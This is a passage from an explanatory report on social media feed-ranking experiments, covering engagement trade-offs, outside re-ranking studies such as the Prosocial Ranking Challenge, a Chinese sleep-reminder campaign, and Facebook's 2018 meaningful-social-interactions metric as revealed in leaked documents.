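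Facebook removed many of the quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group of users. The terms against clickbait and ad-heavy pages made the most difference. After one month, the group saw around 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active overall. A one-month test could therefore have seemed to support removing the terms for everyone.

### Why a two-week test can reject a change that pays over a year

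According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms usually decide on launches after tests of one or two weeks, and measure a team's progress against a holdout over 6 to 12 months. A change that fails the short test is never included in the longer comparison, so the holdout can reveal harm from launched changes but not the benefits rejected ones would have had.

Suppose a platform has 1 billion sessions a week and demotes clickbait. Sessions immediately fall by 0.5%, because people have less to click on. As users learn that the feed has improved they return more often, and the effect approaches a gain of 0.4%. If the learning follows an exponential curve like Google's, with an invented time scale of ten weeks, then:

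change in sessions after t weeks = 0.4% − 0.9% × e^(−t/10)

| Period since the change | Average change in sessions | Total sessions gained or lost |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 weeks | −0.42% | −8 million |
| First 8 weeks | −0.22% | −18 million |
| First 26 weeks | +0.08% | +21 million |
| First 52 weeks | +0.23% | +118 million |

If the guardrail blocks any change that causes a loss above 0.1%, this change clearly fails after two weeks. Adding more users to the test would only make the rejection more certain, because the test correctly measures the effect over those two weeks. But the weekly effect turns positive after about eight weeks, and the company makes up its earlier losses after about nineteen.

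An analyst could look at the trend instead of the average. In this example the loss shrinks from 0.50% to 0.34% during the test, which a platform with Instagram's traffic might be able to detect, but smaller companies would struggle to. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) reports a four-week test of a retention-focused ranking at a Japanese job-matching service, with about 20,000 users in each group. The estimated odds of a user leaving were 4% lower with this ranking, but the result was too noisy to distinguish from no effect (p = 0.13).

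A company also cannot assume that an early loss will reverse. Facebook's loss from the chronological feed was still growing when the test ended, and Twitter's lasted for years. To find out whether a loss will reverse, a company has to run a long test or build a model that predicts the test's result. Google's researchers found such a model hard to build because each data point took about three months to collect.

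### Demoting posts that users called "bad for the world"

In 2020 Facebook tested a change that worked as intended but also reduced visits. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that the company had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. A team trained a model to predict these ratings and demoted the posts it predicted users would rate bad.

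Facebook tested a change to its feed that demoted objectionable posts. The posts became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote in an internal summary. The team then tested a version that demoted more posts, but each one less strongly. This version left more objectionable material in the feed than the first but didn't reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

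A Facebook spokesman replied that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the employees who spoke to the reporters had no authority over such decisions. Both claims could be true, since the summary shows only that the fall in sessions led the team to redesign its own proposal, which it could have done without any executive rejecting the original.

Facebook weakened the change because sessions fell, even though the stronger setting worked, which is fairly strong evidence that the limit was organisational rather than technical. The report gives neither the size of the fall nor the length of the test, so it is unclear how large a loss the company was refusing to accept. The loss may have been temporary, since sessions might have recovered as watch time did at YouTube, but if they had kept falling, Facebook would have faced a real trade-off.

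Users' ratings of posts as "bad for the world" are also an imperfect measure of harm. Former employees have claimed Facebook chose the question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Participants in the 2024 workshop said people often answer differently when asked whether a post is good for the world than when asked whether they like it.

Other Facebook tests showed that engineers could steer what people saw. In a 15-day test in 2020, engineers added predicted answers to the question "is this worth your time?" to the ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In 2022, a model that predicted dislikes, partly from clicks on the X in the corner of a post, reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10%. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how either test affected sessions, so it is unclear whether the changes reduced use of Facebook.

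### Benefits that are hard to detect

Ranking changes seldom have a measurable effect on how people feel about their lives. Cunningham and colleagues put the typical effect on broad outcomes such as well-being and polarisation below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its new ranking and found no difference in general well-being compared with a group kept off it for six months. Project Daisy, Instagram's test of hiding like counts, reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on well-being.

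A small average effect can hide larger effects on some groups. A 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them and no change for the rest, and diet videos that most people can watch safely may harm someone with an eating disorder. Experiments on individual users also miss effects that spread through society, so these results don't show that feeds are harmless.

These experiments put people who want to change a recommender at a disadvantage when the company decides whether to launch the change. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, a company needs about 6,300 survey answers in each group. For an effect of 0.01, it needs about 157,000. Server logs record every user's sessions at almost no extra cost. A reviewer may therefore see a precisely measured loss in sessions but no clear benefit, because the survey was too small to detect one.

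Narrower goals are easier to measure. One platform at the workshop said it was possible to reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but quite difficult to raise general well-being. To get a safety change through launch review, a company probably has to choose a specific outcome, such as unwanted contact, and measure it from the start.

### Ranking models trained on surveys

Asking people about individual posts makes the benefit easier to see. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used predicted survey answers in some form. One reported that its predictions typically correlated with the real answers at only about 0.2. Some platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

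Meta has published results from a test of a Facebook Reels recommendation model trained on user surveys. The model improved both retention and engagement. Low survey ratings fell by 6.84%, and violations of the platform's integrity rules fell by 0.34%. Meta's post doesn't give the length of the test. The company now also uses the model to find candidate videos.

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, another team at Meta, compared three survey questions to find which best predicts whether people come back. Each question had more than 58,000 responses, from 18 countries in total. The questions asked how well a video matched the user's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it.

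Adding answers to the question about returning raised a model's accuracy at predicting next-day use from 78% to 83%. The other two questions made no significant difference. The team then trained a second model to predict the answers, boosted videos with a predicted probability above 0.76, and demoted those below 0.38. In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03% (margin of error 0.026) and reports of bad content fell by about 1.4%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish any longer-term value to users.

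If a company picks the survey question that best predicts return visits, it will tend to find that satisfaction and retention agree. Answers to a question about whether users regretted the last half hour might conflict with retention, and the question might be more useful for that reason. *Retentive Relevance* is best understood as an improved way to pursue retention, with fewer unpleasant posts as a side effect.

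*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as a direct reflection of true satisfaction. The practitioners at the workshop were more doubtful. Several said that people almost always give a 4 or a 5 on five-point scales, which is why one YouTube survey offered mostly superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding".

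YouTube has used surveys in its recommendations for years. Its own account of the system defines "valued watchtime" as time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars, and describes a model that predicts ratings for people who don't answer the surveys. A YouTube help page names long-term viewer satisfaction as one of the company's two goals. Neither source reports how the surveys affect watch time.

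A September 2026 interview suggests that viewing figures still strongly influence YouTube's decisions. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* reports that Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, said the company doesn't want to assume all watch time is valuable, but would not have released a redesign of its desktop homepage if the change had reduced viewership. After viewers complained in surveys about seeing the same recommendations too often, YouTube tested recommending a video to a viewer no more than eight times. People sometimes clicked on later recommendations, which complicated the case for a limit, and YouTube hasn't published the outcome.

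LinkedIn's published ranking goals are closer to the older pattern of optimising for engagement. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) lists dwelling on a post, liking it, commenting and sharing among the actions the feed optimises for. The key live metrics are time spent and the volume of likes, comments and reshares. Cunningham and colleagues report that LinkedIn also uses a prediction of whether a post shares knowledge or advice. That prediction is a judgement about the post and doesn't come from asking its readers.

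### What the companies' measurements leave out

Even the year-long experiments mostly judge success by retention, which is itself a measure of engagement. Suppose a change helps people finish what they came for and visit four times a week instead of five. They may be better off, but the company would record 20% fewer sessions, both in the first two weeks and a year later. To recognize the benefit, the company would need a target metric that counts shorter or less frequent visits as a possible success, rather than a longer test.

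Published gains can also overstate the effect on the service as a whole. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) describes a test at Google News in which better recommendations raised the click-through rate by about 30% among relatively active users. The extra clicks replaced clicks on other parts of the page, so total clicks did not rise.

Companies also choose which experiments to publish. In its engineering posts, Meta reports surveys that increased engagement and systems that sent fewer notifications and got a higher click-through rate. Facebook did not ship the stronger "bad for the world" demotion, and the public knows about it because reporters obtained an internal summary.

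## Experiments by outside researchers on re-ranked feeds

Outside researchers have also experimented with real people's feeds, which matters because companies decide which of their own tests to publish. Some researchers worked with a company, which changed the ranking for volunteers on its own servers. Others asked volunteers to install a browser extension that reorders, hides or adds posts before they appear on the screen. Extensions don't need the company's permission, but they don't work in phone apps, and they start with posts that the platform's ranking has already selected.

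Most of these studies measured affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political party than towards the opposing one. Researchers usually ask people to rate these feelings on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100.

### Chronological feeds in the 2020 election

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment run with Meta's cooperation from 24 September to 23 December 2020. More than 20,000 users on Facebook and more than 20,000 on Instagram consented to take part, and a random share of them got a feed with the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their affective polarisation didn't measurably change, though the study was designed to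 detect effects as small as about 0.032 standard deviations.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) counts this experiment among drastic interventions that cut use by 20 to 50%. Facebook's own test in 2018, which was much shorter, reduced use by far less.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) questioned the result in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointing out that the ordinary feed had changed during the experiment. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had compared the chronological feed with this altered one. They acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but didn't report these changes.

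Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one, which makes the algorithmic share about 59% as large. If the emergency changes lowered the algorithmic share by the full 24% throughout the study, it would have been about 78% as large without them (59 ÷ 0.76). The ordinary ranking would then have reduced untrustworthy content by about 22% instead of 41%.

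On this arithmetic the original finding shrinks but keeps its direction. The correction could be smaller, because the drop covers only about seven of the study's thirteen weeks. It could also be larger, since a surge in false election claims may have hidden part of the measures' effect. (The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.)

The emergency changes may be more informative about steerability than the experiment they disrupted. They suggest that Facebook could quickly and sharply reduce one kind of content through ranking. Anthony Paik, one of Bagchi's co-authors, told Courthouse News that companies can curb misinformation this way but may lack a financial incentive to do so.

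Critics have also questioned Meta's role in the research. Meta funded the study and supplied 12 co-authors, though it had no right to approve the paper before publication. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) notes that the collaboration's independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission". In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), González-Bailón and Lazer, two of the academics involved, reject the charge that industry partners controlled how the team coded its variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate, and that Meta deployed the emergency measures intentionally while researchers were collecting data. Meta's deliberate change to the feed isn't evidence that it meant to influence the study.

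### Hiding or demoting hostile posts

In a 2023 experiment on X, switching people between chronological and algorithmic feeds did not change affective polarisation, according to the review of earlier work in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). Chronological feeds aren't designed to reduce hostility, and more recent studies have targeted specific kinds of content instead.

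One reason to re-rank feeds is that users may not want what engagement ranking selects. Smitha Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about individual tweets from their engagement-ranked and chronological feeds. The engagement-ranked feed showed more angry tweets and more hostility towards political opponents than the chronological one, and users did not prefer the political tweets it chose. Ranking by users' stated preferences would have reduced this hostility, though it might also have shown people more tweets from their own political side. The researchers compared tweets without changing anyone's feed, so they could not measure whether people would use Twitter less under such a ranking.

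George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic content from randomly chosen users for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. Stray and colleagues cite the experiment as causal evidence that toxic content attracts engagement. A company would therefore have a commercial reason to hesitate before removing such content, even if its filter worked perfectly.

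Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, moved hostile posts down the feed instead of hiding them. The paper is a preprint of a study that *Science* published in 2025. A language model checked political posts on X for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four.

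The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X in a browser for ten days in the summer of 2024. For the first three days the extension changed nothing. In one experiment it then demoted hostile posts, and participants saw 91% fewer of them than a control group. Their feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees, with a margin of error of about 2 degrees. In a parallel experiment, the extension added hostile posts and feelings cooled by 2.5 degrees. People also felt less angry and sad while scrolling a feed with fewer hostile posts, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

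The effect on use is less clear. The preprint reports no significant change in time spent, visits, likes or reposts, but The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* says participants with calmer feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. The preprint's figures don't rule out a loss. People with calmer feeds opened X 1.49 times a day, compared with 1.53 in the control group. That difference of 2.6% is too small to distinguish from chance in a study of 727 people. A large platform's own tests would easily detect a loss of this size, and the company would probably reject the change because of it.

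Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. If that holds elsewhere, a company might lose little engagement by replacing hostile political posts with moderate ones, and more by showing fewer political posts. But this analysis was exploratory, and its result does not fit well with the loss that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues measured.

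### Five alternative rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues ran a much longer test. They held a competition for alternative rankings, chose three entries and added two of their own. A browser extension then applied them to Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. The sample was 9,386 people, each of whom kept either the normal feeds or got one of these rankings on all three platforms:

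- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar material.
- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value.
- Challenging Stereotypes inserted posts in which liberals or conservatives took positions that people don't associate with their side.
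- Add News inserted stories from 95 credible outlets, matched to the user's interests.

The second of these is a value model without any engagement predictions. Roughly, it calculates:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

On average across the five rankings, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. In the United States, that gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year over four decades. Two rankings had a significant effect on their own: Add News (0.044 standard deviations) and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic (0.042). The 2020 Facebook study found no significant effect, but it could easily have missed an average effect as small as 0.027.

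The evidence for reduced polarisation is moderate. The pooled result was statistically significant at the usual threshold, but polarisation was one of ten planned outcomes, and only 3,739 people completed the last survey. All five estimates pointed the same way, which strengthens the evidence. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly under Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic looks like the best candidate for a real feed, since it reduced polarisation without a significant decline in people's reported experience.

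Time spent fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. Stray and colleagues call these effects small, but a company might not. For someone who spends 30 minutes a day on Facebook (an invented figure), 22 seconds is 1.2%, more than most of the losses in companies' own published tests. The extension also couldn't record phone use, so a person who switched to a phone would seem to have cut down.

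The increase on X is harder to explain. If X had already tuned its feed to maximise time spent, any change should have reduced that time. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform may not have reached the point where every social gain reduces engagement. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it doesn't know why the platforms differed.

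WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes another project, in which Meta employees and academics change Facebook's own feed ranking for volunteers so that it responds to their feedback over several months. This design can measure whether asking users directly leads to a feed they prefer. Unlike a browser extension, it isn't limited to the posts the platform sends to the browser.

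### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

In the extension experiments, researchers controlled the final order of the feed. But when a company changes its own feed, its models keep learning from how people react. Luo and colleagues studied a case in which this learning seems to have worked against the change.

One of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users, ran a campaign against late-night viewing from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform added a constant, b, to the score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m.:

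score = usual score + b

The boost stopped for each user once a reminder had appeared in the feed, so it placed at most one video per user, on a platform that serves the average user about 400 a day. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 others.

| Difference from the control group | Campaign week | Next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +3.6% to +6.9% |
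| Total app use | +2.18% | about +0.8% to +1.0% for six weeks, then no detectable effect |
| Live-stream viewing | no detectable effect | no detectable effect |

These averages include many people who never saw a reminder. About 18% of the boosted group received one, compared with 2% of the control group. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use nearly doubled during the campaign week among users who received a reminder because of the boost.

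Their explanation is "forced exploration". Suppose a recommender underestimates how much someone likes celebrity entertainment. It shows that person little of it, so it collects little evidence that could correct the mistake. Retraining and changing a model is costly, and weak evidence doesn't trigger an update. When the campaign puts a celebrity in the feed and the user responds, the evidence becomes strong enough to trigger one. The updated model stays in place after the boost ends.

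An example with invented numbers illustrates their formal model. A user would watch most if 30% of the feed were celebrity-related, but the system estimates this share at 10% and serves 10%. After each period, it moves its estimate part of the way towards 30%, by an amount that depends on how informative the new data are. It changes the feed only if the estimate has moved by more than 5 percentage points. In the simplest version, viewing equals 1 − (0.30 − share served)².

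| | Without the campaign | With the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the new data | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| New estimate | 12% | 20% |
| Share served afterwards | 10% (no update) | 20% |
| Viewing afterwards (best possible = 100) | 96 | 99 |

Luo and colleagues couldn't observe the platform's models, so they inferred the update from people's feeds. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos was 3.9% higher in relative terms than in the control group, and the share of anime was 2.5% higher. Books and cars lost share. Categories that celebrity fans already tended to see gained the most. People also became more likely to watch what the app recommended, but that increase didn't follow the same pattern, which counts against the idea that the reminders simply advertised celebrity content. The campaign had no effect on live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't select.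 This suggests that users hadn't just grown fonder of the app.

Randomisation makes the evidence for increased use fairly convincing, at least at night. The mechanism is less certain. Celebrity entertainment's share rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than gaming's. Perhaps people who stay up later watch more games and anime, and the recommender responded to that rather than to a hidden taste for celebrities. Luo and colleagues also report that celebrity content increased most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of it, as their model predicts, but the differences between groups could be due to chance.

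The campaign is a clear failure of technical steerability, because the setting did the opposite of what the company said it wanted. But it doesn't show that the company was unable to reduce late-night use. The platform added appealing videos to a feed that still ranked by expected viewing, so anything its models learned from the responses would help increase viewing. Switching off autoplay at 1 a.m. or giving watch time a lower weight at night, neither of which the experiment tested, wouldn't have taught the models the same thing. Weak evidence also suggests that the reminders deterred some people, since late-night use fell slightly in the boosted group among users who had not been on the app at night in the previous week.

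A team judged on how many people received a reminder would have reported a success. Luo and colleagues recommend following such changes for longer and checking how the recommender responds. They also note that companies could deliberately use similar campaigns to find out what else people will watch, which would turn a well-being measure into a tool for raising engagement.

### Changing one feed and changing a platform

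These experiments measure the direct effect of giving some people a different feed while nearly everyone else keeps the old one. If a platform changed the feed for everyone, people would also see different posts because their friends had changed what they shared.

Suppose a new ranking directly narrows someone's party gap by 1.5 points, and each point by which their contacts' gaps narrow takes off another 0.3, because the contacts share less hostile material. (The 0.3 is invented.) With everyone on the new ranking, the total effect would be:

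1.5 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 2.1 points

An experiment on a few thousand scattered users would still measure about 1.5, however large the second effect is, because their contacts' feeds would stay the same.

Creators would adapt too. Stray and colleagues expect journalists and politicians to write more constructively if that brings them more readers, and they give this as a reason to expect larger benefits from a platform-wide change. The models of gaming discussed earlier suggest that the benefits could also shrink. The people who wrote the posts in this experiment weren't trying to score well on the classifiers. Once a compassionate tone brings more readers, people who profit from outrage can learn to imitate it, and the score may stop identifying the posts that reduce hostility.

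On the Chinese platform, data from the boosted group also helped train the system that served the control group. If that shared training moved both groups in the same direction, the comparison understates the campaign's effect.

How much a company would lose is just as hard to extrapolate. A calmer Facebook feed might reduce the time people spend there by more than the extension test suggests if a rival responded with a more compelling feed, or by less if people's friends stayed and the posts improved. The researchers also made few changes to most of their rankings for months, whereas a company keeps retuning its weights and might gradually undo the change.

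Platform-wide changes, by contrast, reach publishers as well as users but leave no untouched group for comparison. Bagchi and colleagues therefore had to rely on before-and-after figures to study Facebook's emergency measures in 2020. Randomising whole regions or clusters of friends would combine some of the advantages of both designs, but it needs a company's cooperation. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are instead building recommender software for Bluesky and other apps on the same open network. People who post there could adapt to the new rankings, though users who choose such a feed may differ from those who don't.

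## Leaked documents on Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook gave its News Feed teams a new target metric, meaningful social interactions (MSI), which was a weighted count of comments, reactions, reshares and similar responses. Before the end of the year staff were warning that the metric rewarded anger, and they spent much of the next two years trying to correct it. Outsiders know about this because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents in 2021. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues count more than 1,300 of them in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*.

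### A decline in commenting

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017. Original posts, such as a photo and a few lines about a dog that had died, had been declining for years despite the company's efforts. Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal investigation, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reports that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined". The teams suspected that video and other professional content was part of the problem.

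Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, publicly presented the new metric as a sacrifice for users' well-being. Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018) reports that product teams would no longer aim to help people find relevant content, and that he expected time spent on Facebook to fall in the short term. It fell by roughly 5%, according to Fortune (2018). He cited research suggesting that watching videos passively is worse for people than contact with friends.

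Staff training materials also included a commercial reason for the change. One employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, then added that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." Facebook was willing to lose viewing time, but it expected more comments and more loyal users in return. The launch therefore doesn't show whether the company would accept a lasting loss of engagement to benefit users.

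### How the formula scored a post

Facebook chose the first weights in little more than a month, as Metz describes in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report. The company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments that gave some people extra likes or comments, and estimated how many more original posts they would write as a result. The weights therefore partly reflected what encourages authors to post again, which may differ from what readers value.

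A like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction, or a reshare without added text, was worth 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30, and a comment counted as significant if it had at least five "tokens", roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

The next table applies these values to two invented posts. Friends respond to the first and strangers to the second. The multiplier of 1 for friends is an assumption.

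| | Points each | Friend's photo of a new dog | Publisher's article on immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 60 | 20 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 10 (love) | 14 (angry) |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 4 | 25 |
| Points before multiplier | | 230 | 870 |
| Multiplier | | 1 | 0.3 |
| MSI | | 230 | 261 |

The photo gets more responses (74 against 65), but the article scores higher even though responses from strangers count for much less. Comments make up 86% of the article's points, and a five-word insult counts as much as a five-word congratulation. If comments were worth 15 points instead of 30, the photo would score higher, with 170 points to the article's 149 or so.

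MSI counts actual responses, while the ranking formula uses predicted ones.

### Growth, and an exception for India

The metric succeeded commercially. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests from August 2018, comments were falling more slowly and daily user numbers had mostly improved, but time spent on the platform was down. Metz cites a later internal note in which staff credited MSI with increases in daily users, revenue and time spent looking at the feed. The two accounts may differ on time because the first covers the whole platform and the second only the feed.

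The change also had some benefits for users. Posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy, and people found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. The company's survey of 100,000 people also found no gain in general well-being.

In April 2018 staff found that the meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. They concluded that Facebook could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more videos. By the end of September the company had identified 11 countries where it used a mixture of MSI and video recommendations. Early in 2019 its ranking team decided that MSI was no longer an effective way to increase sessions. This shows that Facebook could reduce its reliance on the metric within months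 when growth was at stake.

### Warnings from publishers, parties and staff

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive material was spreading best. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things white people are "guilty of saying". It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment was long enough to count as significant, the ranking gave the comments alone the same weight as 480,000 likes.

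"MSI ranking isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions," Peretti wrote. He said his staff felt pressure to make bad content or see their work underperform. He had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own researchers looked into the complaint, and in November one of them found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks. The same pattern held for 13 other publishers. This is a correlation, and the analysis doesn't show that the pattern began with MSI.

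Political parties made similar complaints. In an April 2019 report, Facebook researchers described a Polish party whose social media team estimated that the ranking change had shifted the party's posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their own choices, but the researchers heard much the same from Taiwan and India.

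Facebook had run three tests of MSI on subsets of users before launch, but small tests like these give publishers and political parties little reason to change what they post.

Several conservatives interviewed about Facebook by the law firm Covington (2019) believed the change had cut the reach of conservative news more than that of liberal news. Breitbart, a right-wing site, did lose 46% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. Yet Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study in which shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties. The researchers said only that a ranking change might be the cause. Both findings could be right, because one concerns news sites and the other local parties.

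The best outside estimate of the effect on political content comes from Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*. They collected posts from a sample of the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, and compared the period after January 2018 with a forecast from earlier trends. The political share of posts was 15.5% above the forecast in the first year and 22.1% above it by the fourth, although the number of political posts barely changed. These increases are relative, so a share of 16% would become about 18.5% in the first year.

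Zaman and colleagues conclude that the new ranking filtered non-political posts out of people's feeds. However, their data cover what pages published, whether or not Facebook showed it to anyone. The number of political posts held steady while their share rose 15.5%, which implies about 13% fewer posts in total. A likelier explanation is therefore that non-political pages lost their audience and posted less. Zaman and colleagues caution that elections and other changes to Facebook may have affected the trend.

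### Downstream MSI

Facebook's data scientists traced much of the problem to reshares, where they found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent". In April 2019 one of them proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who don't know or follow the original poster. Later the team focused on downstream MSI, a part of the ranking formula that raised a post's score if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again.

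This simplified example uses invented numbers and leaves out the multipliers for closeness. The software is choosing whether to show a user called Ana a news article or a friend's photo.

| Predicted points | Article | Photo |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's like | 0 | 0.40 × 1 = 0.4 |
| Ana's comment | 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 | 0.03 × 30 = 0.9 |
| Ana's reshare | 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 | 0 |
| Score without downstream MSI | 0.4 | 1.3 |
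| Responses from others if Ana reshares | 0.02 × 200 = 4.0 | 0 |
| Score with downstream MSI | 4.4 | 1.3 |

Ana is much more likely to respond to the photo than to share the article. The software still shows her the article first because it predicts that, if she did share it, a long argument would follow among people she may never have met. Practitioners from other companies described the same weakness at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues held. Several said that the negative relationship between quality and sharing was especially strong for posts with long reshare chains or high predicted downstream engagement.

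Early tests showed that reducing the downstream term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to other subjects. After meeting with Zuckerberg, she wrote in an April 2020 memo that he was open to testing the idea but didn't think Facebook could "go broad". She reported, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

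The condition was very hard to meet because MSI counts comments and reshares, and the downstream term is meant to find posts that will produce them. Removing the term would almost certainly lower MSI, even if all the lost comments were insults. The team could have met the condition only by also changing the metric or by persuading Zuckerberg that the loss was too small to be "material". Hagey and Horwitz do not give a measured loss or define "material".

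Limiting the change to civic and health posts was more cautious, but it was also technically harder and less reliable, especially in countries where Facebook expected violence. The company's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal note, announces a one-month test in such countries. Staff planned to compare three measures: removing the downstream share term for all posts, slowing posts that were spreading fast, and demoting posts at least two reshares from their source. They wanted measures that didn't depend on a post's subject, because the software that recognised civic posts missed many of them in these countries.

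In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale* quotes a Journal report that the company had actually removed those signals from its ranking of civic content entirely. Lars Backstrom, the vice-president in charge of feed ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics the disadvantages of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also used modified ranking for civic and health content.

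### The weight of an angry reaction

Facebook originally counted each emoji reaction, including "love" and "angry", as five likes. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised press coverage that implied the company had given extra weight to anger alone. But before MSI launched, an employee had asked whether the weighting would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones.

Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that Facebook cut all the reactions to four points in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts with misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Staff proposed cutting the weights of "angry", "wow" and "haha", but the company dropped a plan to do so worldwide at the last minute. An employee later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won, because the company preferred not to distinguish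 between emotions. Another attempt later in the year also failed.

In 2020, further research showed that people disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts. Facebook first cut every reaction to 1.5 points, then in September set "angry" to 0 and "love" and "sad" to 2. Before that, staff asked the communications department whether a value of 0 or 0.5 for "angry" would be easier to defend in public. The company also stopped counting single-character comments, which had each been worth 15 likes.

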